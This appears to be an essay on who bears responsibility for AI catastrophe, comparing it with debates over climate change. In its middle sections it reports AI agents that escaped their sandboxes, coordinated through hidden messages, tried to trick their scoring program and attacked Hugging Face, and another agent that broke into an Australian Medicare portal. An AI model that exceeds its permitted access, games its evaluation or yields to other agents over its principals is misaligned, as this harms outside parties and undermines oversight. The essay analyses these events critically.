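Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to catastrophe that could involve almost everyone and requires no criminals or disobedient machines. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't run without human work. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People can buy coffee because farmers and baristas want to earn money, and they can afford it because someone pays for their own work. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, people lose much of their influence over these institutions.

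Firms would have good reasons to let this happen. A company that insists on human approval for every investment and choice of supplier will decide more slowly than a rival that leaves these decisions to AI, and may lose customers. Its managers may therefore hand over decisions even if they don't want an economy run by machines. Workers also have little reason to spend years learning a profession that AI is about to take over. Fewer people can then do the job, which gives firms another reason to automate it.

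Governments face similar pressures. A government that automates its offices, police and army saves money and keeps up with foreign rivals, and its AI officials don't take bribes. Voters might well approve, because crime could fall and public services could improve. But a state that gets its revenue from AI companies rather than from people's wages depends less on its citizens, as already happens in some countries that live off oil. With an automated army, it also depends less on soldiers, who can refuse orders. Elections could continue even as politicians relied on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

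Remedies can make people more dependent in another way. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would rely on the state for their living just when it had stopped relying on them. In the milder version of the scenario, people stay rich but no longer decide much. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

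The catastrophe in this account only requires people and institutions to keep "following their local incentives". It could happen without anyone seizing power and without a misaligned AI, since every AI system might do exactly what its owner asked.

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both scenarios make people too passive. He says they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow things down. He expects protest movements and serious conflict, which could change the course of events. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They name strikes and boycotts as ways people steer an economy, but point out that a strike loses its force when the employer can replace the strikers with software. They also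 think it is still possible to intervene.

But as Jedlička has noticed, Kulveit and colleagues write that the danger could come from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". Malm complained that historians of coal wrote in much the same way.

### Structural risk

The idea that AI could do harm without a culprit predates both scenarios. In 2019, researchers usually divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this division covers only the last step before the harm. They proposed a structural perspective, in which researchers examine how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation affects their use of the technology. Structural risk is the danger that arises from the pressures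 such situations create.

One of their examples is the First World War. European armies depended on railways with interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis in which most decisions were defensive into a general war, even though the trains worked as intended.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that, in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They mention climate change as an outcome that can happen without anyone wanting it. Their structural perspective therefore describes something close to diffuse agency.

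The other main example is harder to describe without mentioning particular people. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had turned off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The engineers were under real pressure, but they were still the ones who turned off the braking, and some of the pressure came from particular managers.

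Calling a risk "structural" can hide who is responsible for it. In an online debate, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah commented that the word sounded to him as though no specific person or organisation had been in the wrong. He noted that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes even though they call them accidents. Malm and Hornborg object to the word "humanity" for the same reason. They would accept that underlying conditions matter more than the final trigger, but would ask who created those conditions.

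### What users, firms, investors and writers contribute

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven. That is more than twice the number of well-off people, roughly half a billion, who caused half of the warming since 1990. Whether these users share responsibility for AI risk in the same way depends not only on their number but also on whether a person's contribution makes a difference, whether they know what it contributes to, and whether they could withhold it without giving up too much.

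A driver who burns 1,000 litres of petrol a year releases about 2.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which warms the planet by roughly a trillionth of a degree. That is a minute effect, but it is real whatever other drivers do. Most drivers now know that petrol contributes to warming, and how easily they could stop depends on where they live. A subsistence herder who owns no vehicle burns no petrol and has nothing to give up. (The animals produce some methane, but the herder can't live without them.)

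The table applies the three tests to people who take part in AI. The answers are judgements, not measurements.

| Participant | Does it make a difference? | Is it knowing? | Could they stop at reasonable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | A tiny one that adds up | Usually | Depends on the alternatives |
| Herder with no vehicle | Burns no petrol | Does not arise | Nothing to give up |
| Casual chatbot user | Tiny and hard to measure | Rarely | Usually, for now |
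| Firm that adopts AI | Some, within its industry | Partly | Often not alone |
| Large investor | Yes, when it supplies new money | Usually | Yes |
| Small saver | Almost none | Rarely | Usually, with some effort |
| Author of training text | Almost none | Rarely | Not once a developer has the text |

How much users contribute to AI risk depends on the kind of catastrophe. If one new system takes over, users at most helped pay for it, while the developer decided what to train. In gradual disempowerment, users contribute by handing over tasks to AI, which is closer to burning petrol. But every litre of petrol has about the same effect, whereas asking a chatbot for a recipe may do no harm and letting it choose whom to hire may do a good deal. Nobody has estimated how much each task reduces human influence.

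Most users can easily stop using AI today. Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change as people do more of their work and socializing through AI, because those who refuse to use it will be left out. If so, stopping is easiest now, when users have little reason to think they are doing harm, and will be hard by the time the harm is obvious. Drivers had a similar problem, since many towns had been built around the car before most people had heard of global warming.

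Firms that adopt AI have more influence than users, and they have a closer counterpart in Malm's history than frontier developers do. The mill owners bought engines that others had built, in Malm's view to gain power over their workers. A company that replaces its staff with AI is in the same position, and it too gets a workforce that can't strike. Managers know when they are replacing people, but they may not know that the combined effect of many firms doing so could be a loss of human control. A firm that holds back alone may lose business to a competitor, but it can still join others in asking for common rules.

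Investors differ greatly in how much influence they have. A fund that puts a billion dollars of new money into a developer helps decide whether the next training run happens, and it can read the warnings and invest elsewhere. A nurse whose pension fund holds some technology shares has made no such decision. If the pension fund sells those shares, another investor buys them and the company loses no money directly.

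The people whose writing developers used for training have the weakest connection to the danger. Most of them wrote for other readers, often long before the models existed, and removing one person's words would barely change a large model. Together, though, they can shape a model without meaning to. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes presented itself as "Sydney", an unstable character that could be manipulative or hostile, and users posted the conversations online. According to Kulveit and colleagues, those posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. It would be odd to blame the users for what developers did with their posts.

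### How far the builders shape everyone else's choices

The usual reply is that users and firms choose only from what developers offer. A developer decides what its model can do, how much it costs and whether it asks for human approval before acting. Developers can also influence the law, much as oil producers do by lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of that money on changing policy and public opinion, which would give them still more economic power.

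Technology companies have already put pressure on a government. In February 2021, Australia proposed a law that would make platforms pay for the news they carried. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search service, before the two sides reached an agreement. If a government has trouble regulating such companies, an individual user has even less influence over them.

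*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These judgments don't establish who caused the risks.

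The many people who adopt AI also influence the few who develop it. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People therefore choose twice, first when they invent a technology and again when they adopt it. Those who want a technology can also pay others to invent it. Employers who want cheaper labour and armies that want faster weapons give developers a reason to build systems that meet those demands.

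For the same reason, restraining developers might not be enough to stop a gradual loss of control. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), managing this risk depends in large part on how societies adopt AI and make sure that people can still meet their needs. Governments and adopting firms would therefore have a larger role here than in preventing a dangerous training run.

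The cause-side claim is therefore strongest when a newly trained system takes over soon after its developer builds it. The users whose subscriptions helped pay for it are then only part of the background, as early humans' control of fire was to the steam engine. The claim is weaker if the takeover succeeds only because other people have already connected AI to power grids and factories. Kasirzadeh's decisive catastrophe depends on such connections, and the firms and governments that adopt AI would make many of them.

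AI risk most resembles climate change in gradual disempowerment, where no single firm or user is decisive and everyone has an understandable reason to continue. Even there, it would be misleading to call "humanity" the cause. The owners and managers who replace workers with AI far outnumber the frontier developers, but they are still a minority, and many of the people they replace will have had no say. Malm and Hornborg's argument about the mill owners could also apply to these owners and managers.

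## Does a misaligned AI's own agency reduce its makers' responsibility?

In gradual disempowerment, every AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. A misaligned AI does not, so its makers can blame the AI for the harm it causes. Coal companies have had no such excuse, because carbon dioxide has no aims and nobody can claim that it chose to warm the planet. Anyone looking for the cause of that warming has to consider what people did, but someone looking for the cause of harm by a misaligned AI might blame the AI and look no further.

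Written out as an argument, the excuse goes like this:

1. A misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe is an agent.
2. When an agent acts freely, the responsibility of the people who acted earlier stops there.
3. So the AI's makers are not responsible for the catastrophe.
4. The AI is not human, so the danger comes from outside humanity.
5. So it is pointless to argue about which humans caused it.

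This argument is reconstructed from the way people talk about "rogue AI", and few would defend every step. If it were sound, it would refute the cause-side claim, because humans would no more have caused an AI catastrophe than they would an asteroid impact.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on the first step comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which are copies of a model that act on a computer by themselves. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, inside a sealed-off virtual computer called a sandbox.

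According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an accidental flaw in the test. They looked for ways to trick the program that scored them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

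Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that noted it should not harm real systems and stopped, then resumed when another agent told it to proceed. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to AI systems that they say are often unreliable.

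### How much agency the argument needs

METR's investigators write about what the agents believed and wanted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett began to develop an account of agency in 1971 on which a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them is a good way to predict what it will do. On this account, it hardly matters whether the investigators meant their words literally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pass Dennett's test easily, since it is hard to describe 700 programs dividing up work without mentioning their goals. But passing doesn't prove much, because Dennett was willing to count a thermostat as a very simple case of a thing with beliefs and desires.

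Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a somewhat stricter account in 2004. They defined an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without a prompt from outside, and can change the rules it follows. They thought such a machine could be a source of evil and that people could fairly correct it or switch it off, but they did not think it could deserve blame. The argument that an AI's agency excuses its makers depends on ignoring the difference between being a source of evil and deserving blame.

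More demanding accounts set conditions for blame. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a person, unlike most animals, cares which of his desires he acts on. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza added in 1998 that a responsible agent must respond to reasons, including moral ones, and must decide in a way that is its own. The agents that refused seem to have responded to a moral reason. But one agent dropped its scruples after a message from another, which suggests that the response could be shallow. A model's written reasoning also isn't always a reliable guide to why it acts.

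The agents' way of deciding is harder to see as their own. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that the training then reinforced it. OpenAI had also left the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get out of the July evaluation. When it added them in the same kind of test, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s showed that people's behaviour also depends heavily on their instructions. But Milgram had not raised his volunteers, whereas OpenAI trained the model as well as setting the task and choosing the instructions.

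Derk Pereboom has a thought experiment about such a case. Neuroscientists shape a man from the beginning of his life so that he usually reasons selfishly, and he eventually commits a murder. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame, but none of them would excuse the neuroscientists. (The neuroscientists wanted the murder, of course, and OpenAI did not want the attack.)

The excuse therefore uses "agent" in two senses. Today's systems are agents in Dennett's sense, but so are dogs, and owners remain responsible when their dogs bite. An agent in Fischer and Ravizza's sense might relieve the people who acted before it of responsibility, but today's systems probably don't qualify. Later systems may, so the second step of the excuse needs to be tested separately.

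### When a later act breaks the chain

The second step describes what lawyers call a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act, which is a later act that breaks the causal link between an earlier one and the harm. In the standard study, published in 1959, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that the later act must be free, deliberate and informed. The act of a small child, or of someone acting under threat, doesn't normally count.

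The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this idea in 2007. Simon Kennedy had filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The court quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because Bosque, an adult who knew what he was doing, had freely chosen to inject himself. If a misaligned AI were as free and well informed as Bosque, its makers might hope to avoid responsibility for the same reason.

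A different case fits AI developers better. In 1962 three officers were guarding seven young offenders on an island. The officers allegedly went to bed, and the boys took a yacht and damaged another. Although the boys were old enough to know that this was wrong, the House of Lords held in 1970 that the Home Office could be liable, because the officers were there to prevent this sort of thing. A sandbox has the same purpose, and a developer that builds one has foreseen that its agents might misbehave on their own.

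People often compare a developer with the keeper of a dangerous animal. In a 1957 English case, a small dog barked at a circus elephant, which chased the dog and knocked down a booth with people inside. The judge thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus liable without proof of carelessness because elephants as a species can be dangerous. Animals need keepers because they can act on their own, and nobody suggested that the elephant's decision to chase the dog excused the circus.

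If anything, the comparison with a circus and its elephants understates developers' responsibility. A developer shapes its model's habits through training, while a circus doesn't make its elephants. The developer may also know very little about what a new model will do, whereas circuses have centuries of experience of how elephants behave.

Parents are a better comparison for excusing the makers, but a developer that is still training and running its model is closer to the parent of a small child than of an adult. Nobody jails a murderer's mother for having had him. A grown son belongs to a society that can put him on trial, and his mother no longer has any authority over him.

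The AI's agency does reduce its developer's blame in some respects. A firm whose agents attack someone against its wishes has done less wrong than a firm that orders an attack. The developer would also be less responsible if a customer had altered the model, or if the model had spent years designing its own successors. But responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, so holding the AI responsible doesn't automatically reduce the developer's responsibility by the same amount. For example, a man who hires a killer and the killer himself are both fully responsible for the murder.

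### Whether nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a subtler case for excusing developers in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He argued that a person is responsible for a machine only if she can control it, which means knowing roughly what it will do and being able to change that. A machine that learns can behave in ways its makers did not design and cannot predict. It would be unfair to blame them for that behaviour, and the machine is not fit to take the blame either. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that some harms are nobody's responsibility.

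This argument doesn't require the AI to be much of an agent, so it avoids the trouble with the first step. The obvious reply is that people who can't predict a machine usually know they can't, and they can still decide whether to run it, where, and with what precautions. Deborah Johnson argued along these lines in 2015 that a responsibility gap would result from human choices rather than from the technology itself. Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that there is a gap, because people have many ways of holding one another responsible besides blaming whoever had control.

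Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, also in 2021, divided the problem into four gaps. AI may make it hard to find someone who deserves blame, someone who can explain what happened, an official who must answer to the public, or someone who takes on the duty of preventing harm. One gap can occur without the others. After an accident that nobody could have foreseen, for example, there may be no one to punish but plenty of people who can explain it and repair the damage.

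The Hugging Face attack doesn't look like the case Matthias had in mind, because OpenAI had evidence of what might happen. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how significant those observations were. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning for trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate afterwards, knowing what to look for, so the estimate may be generous.

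The real difficulty is the "problem of many hands", which the political scientist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. At OpenAI, some employees had seen the warning signs, and others had the job of responding to the security incident in July. This makes it hard to blame any one employee, but it does not excuse the company.

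### Whom people blamed in 2026

OpenAI wrote in a post that its agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". In the same post, it said that the incident should never have happened and listed its own failures, including missing safeguards and too slow a response to early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

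The outside investigators did not assign blame. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, explains that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards. The fullest published account of OpenAI's mistakes is therefore OpenAI's own. A company has little reason to invent failures, but it can choose which ones to emphasize.

Even a member of the victim's staff did not describe the agent as malicious. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

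In the other case, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This happened on 18 June, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but told the agency that runs the portal only on 10 September, by writing to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent had read aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

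Australian ministers talked about the agent as if it were a person. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, compared the portal's security to a low fence that the agent had climbed, adding, "It wasn't asked to". But Albanese complained to Sam Altman, and KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies had noticed nothing.

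In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions in Sydney from a parliamentary committee. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the break-in accidental and said the company's response "was not good enough". So he admitted fault more readily for the late warning than for the break-in. He also suggested that Australian organisations protect their websites better. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents.

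The government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review, which ended in November. The prime minister blamed "a rogue AI agent" in the announcement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), but the recommendations concern what companies and officials should do. One proposal is to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. The government has not published the review's findings, so it isn't clear how the reviewers divided the blame for the June incident.

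Nobody has faced charges. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which its publisher compiled partly with AI, reports that the federal police opened no investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of a complaint doesn't prove that. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Marles had said in September that the incident "definitely does raise questions" about whether someone had broken the law. If the law doesn't cover such cases, Australia has the kind of gap Matthias described, though its parliament can close it.

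### Between a decision and an accident

Chakrabarty described nuclear war as a decision and warming as an unintended consequence. He compared the industrial way of life to the rabbit hole in *Alice in Wonderland* because people slid into the crisis without seeing where they were going. That description fits Malm's mill owner, but not a developer who warns the public that its products might cause a catastrophe. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, whose company was building AI, put the chance that it goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

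Criminal law places recklessness between intending a harm and causing it by accident. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer's public warnings show that it is conscious of the risk, and a risk of 25 per cent is substantial. Developers would dispute that they disregard the risk, since they spend money on safety. They would also say that it is justified by the benefits of AI or by the likelihood that others would build it less carefully. A surgeon also takes known risks without being called reckless, but her patient has agreed to the operation. Malm and Hornborg's claim about consent applies here, because most of the people whom AI endangers have not consented to the risk.

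Ordinary people often call a known side effect intentional. In a study published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and saying that he doesn't care. Eighty-two per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally. Unlike the chairman, AI developers see the harm as possible rather than certain, and they say they care about it.

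Chakrabarty's contrast is too simple even for his own examples. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and war may have been avoided because the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Nobody would have wanted the war that could have followed, but the governments had built the weapons and accepted the chance of a mistake. An accidental war of this kind is the closest nuclear parallel to an AI catastrophe. Exxon's part in warming also looks less innocent now, because a 2023 study by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found that the company's own scientists had forecast warming accurately from the late 1970s. Several AI developers have said publicly that they know the risk of their work, so they cannot pretend ignorance as Exxon's managers could.

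This creates a problem for the second step, whatever kind of agent an AI is. No AI catastrophe has happened, so developers can't yet be guilty of one, but they are already responsible for exposing other people to the risk. They did that before any misaligned AI acted, so an AI's later act can't relieve them of responsibility for it.

### What "rogue AI" leaves out

The fourth step is the claim that the danger comes from outside humanity. If hostile aliens were on their way to Earth, it would seem silly to argue about which humans were to blame, unless a company had helped the aliens find their way here. Even if a misaligned AI's aims are alien, it is more closely connected to people than those aliens would be, because people built it and chose what to reward in training.

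Malm and Hornborg criticised climate science for turning a social cause back into a natural one by attributing it to human nature. Blaming "the AI" can do the same by attributing harm to the machine's nature. "It went rogue" sounds like a complete explanation, but it leaves out who removed the safeguards and who was in a hurry.

However, treating an AI as an agent need not excuse its makers. The rogue trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings bank in 1995 with secret losses of more than £800 million. He was clearly an agent, and he went to prison, but the official inquiry blamed both him and the bank's managers, who had let him make trades and also keep the records of them. Likewise, OpenAI had to study its agents' reasoning to learn that impossible tasks were part of the cause. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from 198 that no OpenAI model had ever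 solved. Taking an AI's aims seriously can lead investigators back to its makers' choices, and it excuses the makers only if the investigation stops at the AI.

### Companies and capital as agents

Some writers think that non-human agents with dangerous aims have existed for centuries. In the first volume of *Capital*, Marx wrote that value, as it passes from money into goods and back into more money, becomes an "automatic subject". Capital seems to pursue its own growth through whoever owns it. The historian Moishe Postone took this fairly literally and argued that capital, rather than any class, is the real subject of modern history.

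The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar point about companies in a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. Elon Musk had imagined an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang replied that technology companies already behave this way, pursuing growth regardless of what it destroys. He thought that both the imaginary AI and these companies lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether their goals make sense.

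If Marx and Chiang are right, the fossil economy also came from a non-human agent. The argument that a rogue AI's agency reduces its developer's responsibility then proves too much, because mill owners could blame capital as easily as a developer blames its model. Malm and Hornborg can't welcome that, since they want people to know which humans to confront, and nobody can confront what Marx called an "automatic subject." Marx's phrase helps explain why owners in the same position behave alike, but it doesn't show that they had no choice.

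*Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, answers the common objection that "the company wants growth" is only shorthand for what its managers want. It describes cases in which a group reaches a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose that a company will release a model only if the model is both safe and profitable. One director thinks it safe but unprofitable, another thinks it profitable but unsafe, and a third thinks it both. If the board votes on each question separately, it finds the model both safe and profitable, each by two to one, and releases it, even though two of the three directors think the company should not. The decision belongs to the company in a sense in which it doesn't belong to most of the directors. List and Pettit conclude that people should hold companies responsible, but that individuals are responsible too, since they design the company's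 procedures and carry out its decisions.

Chiang's comparison also drew an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who replied in January 2018 that explaining why businessmen might fear a ruthless machine doesn't show that such a machine is harmless. Companies are also limited in ways that a very capable AI might not be. They make decisions slowly, through meetings, and they need employees, who can resign or talk to a journalist. Some of OpenAI's agents also refused to take part in the attack, but hundreds of others continued it, and OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until more than a week after it began.

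Companies show one way that non-human agency can protect the people behind it. The law treats a company as a separate person, and its shareholders usually don't have to pay its debts because legislators granted them that protection. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and one signer, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, said that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for what their machines do.

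## Would a misaligned AI threaten everyone alike?

Part of Malm and Hornborg's objection is that climate change harms people unequally. They were responding to Chakrabarty, who had written that the climate crisis, unlike the crises of capitalism, offers "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged". He cited a drought in Australia and fires in wealthy neighbourhoods of California, although he allowed in the same passage that some people would gain for a while at the expense of others. Malm and Hornborg answered that the rich would have lifeboats "as long as there are human societies on Earth".

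On the evidence each side gave, Malm and Hornborg had the stronger case. A family that loses a house in the Californian hills, for example, often has insurance and somewhere else to live. But their answer applies only while human societies exist. That condition hardly matters for climate change, because few climate scientists expect warming to kill everyone, but it matters for AI, because many of the warnings are about extinction. If every human died, there would be no privileged class left to escape, so the victim-side claim doesn't cover that case.

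Some of the people who build AI have also thought about how to escape a disaster. In 2016 Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur that he could fly to. An attack by AI was one of the disasters he had in mind. According to a 2017 article in *Vanity Fair*, Elon Musk once told Demis Hassabis that people needed a colony on Mars as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. People can escape a flood by moving to higher ground, but a capable AI that wanted everyone dead could go looking for those who had fled.

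### Four senses of "alike"

The claim that an AI threatens everyone alike could mean that everyone would meet the same end, is equally exposed to harm before then, stands to gain equally if the AI works as intended, or has an equal say in taking the risk. Extinction guarantees only the first, and even then a child loses more years of life than an old man.

How unequally people are exposed to harm along the way depends on how long the catastrophe takes. If an AI killed everyone within a day, inequality would have little time to matter. If it gained control over several years, people with savings could cope better with losing their jobs, and hospitals with their own generators could keep working when an attack cut off the power. People inside AI companies would also hear about trouble first. OpenAI knew about its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal for about a month before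 it told the agency that runs the site.

The gains are likely to be even more unequal. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who imagines self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He may lose his job even if AI goes well, and he would die with everyone else if it goes badly enough. An employee with shares in an AI company could become very rich from AI's development, while facing the same risk of death.

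Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has said that nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable and depend on welfare. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) quotes him as saying that people "should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI", but that he lives in a bubble and won't meet them. She also cites a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,000 Americans, which found that they do not consider Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Some people may therefore gain little even from the future AI developers hope for.

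### How much risk each person should accept

The more someone stands to gain if AI goes right, the larger the risk of disaster that is worth accepting for them. Suppose that everyone loses 100 if AI goes wrong, in units that measure how much an outcome matters to the person, not money. If the chance of disaster is p, someone who gains G when things go right breaks even when (1 − p) × G = p × 100. The largest risk worth accepting for that person is therefore G / (G + 100).

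| Person (invented) | Gain if AI goes right | Largest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Founder with a large stake | 50 | 33% |
| Employee with some shares | 10 | 9% |
| Member of the public who gets slightly better services | 1 | 1% |
| Driver who loses his job | −5 | None |

If the real chance of disaster were 20 per cent, going ahead would be in the founder's own interest, but the other three should want him to stop. He could understand the danger and value his own life and still go ahead. So the fact that developers would die too doesn't guarantee that they will be careful enough, since people who face the same death don't necessarily have the same reason to avoid it.

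Economists have done more elaborate versions of this calculation for society as a whole. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He admits the risk figure is made up. The answer depends mostly on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as economists often assume, society should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is about 4 per cent. Even on the first assumption, a risk of 2 per cent a year would make running the AI a bad gamble.

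*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches far more cautious conclusions in some cases. Under one set of assumptions, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most about 0.0028 per cent, or roughly one in 36,000. Results that differ this much are of little use for deciding how much risk to take, but they show which assumptions matter.

Jones's model assumes that everyone gets the higher growth and that everyone dies if the world ends, which puts the whole population in something like the founder's position. (Both calculations give a limit of one third, but that is a coincidence.) If AI enriched only the owners and left Theusch's consumption unchanged, then by Jones's reasoning Theusch should accept no risk.

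Jones does consider people with different amounts of money. He finds that the poor should be more willing to gamble for growth, because extra consumption means more to them, while the rich already have good lives to lose. If we apply his equations to individuals, using the second assumption about consumption and the 1 per cent annual risk, an American who consumes half the national average should accept a total risk of about 11 per cent. Someone who already consumes 1.6 times the average should accept none. On this reckoning, the heads of AI companies should be among the most cautious people in the world, contrary to the usual picture of reckless billionaires. If they aren't, perhaps they think the danger is smaller, expect someone else to build the AI anyway, or want something other than consumption, such as a place in history.

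They might also want longer lives, which would greatly increase the risk they would accept. In a second version of the model, where society takes the whole risk at once, Jones finds that the acceptable chance of extinction is 4.9 per cent if AI brings only growth, and 29 per cent if it also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. He again assumes that everybody benefits. If only some people could afford the treatments, the limit for the rest would stay near 5 per cent.

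Jones also points out that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. But when a tenth of the population is going to die, people with money can usually arrange to be among the survivors. They can't do that when everyone lives or dies together, so Malm and Hornborg's claim about victims doesn't apply to the risk of extinction.

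### Whether anyone agreed to the risk

Malm and Hornborg complained that the species never voted for steam power "either with feet or ballots". Nobody in the 1820s could have put warming to a vote, because hardly anyone had thought of it. By contrast, pollsters are already asking people whether they want superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

Most Americans seem not to want superintelligent AI built. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a September poll by Data for Progress, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Sixty-eight per cent supported the bill, including 63 per cent of Republicans,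 and 25 per cent opposed it. Support may be somewhat overstated, because Data for Progress is a progressive organisation and the bill's sponsors are on the left.

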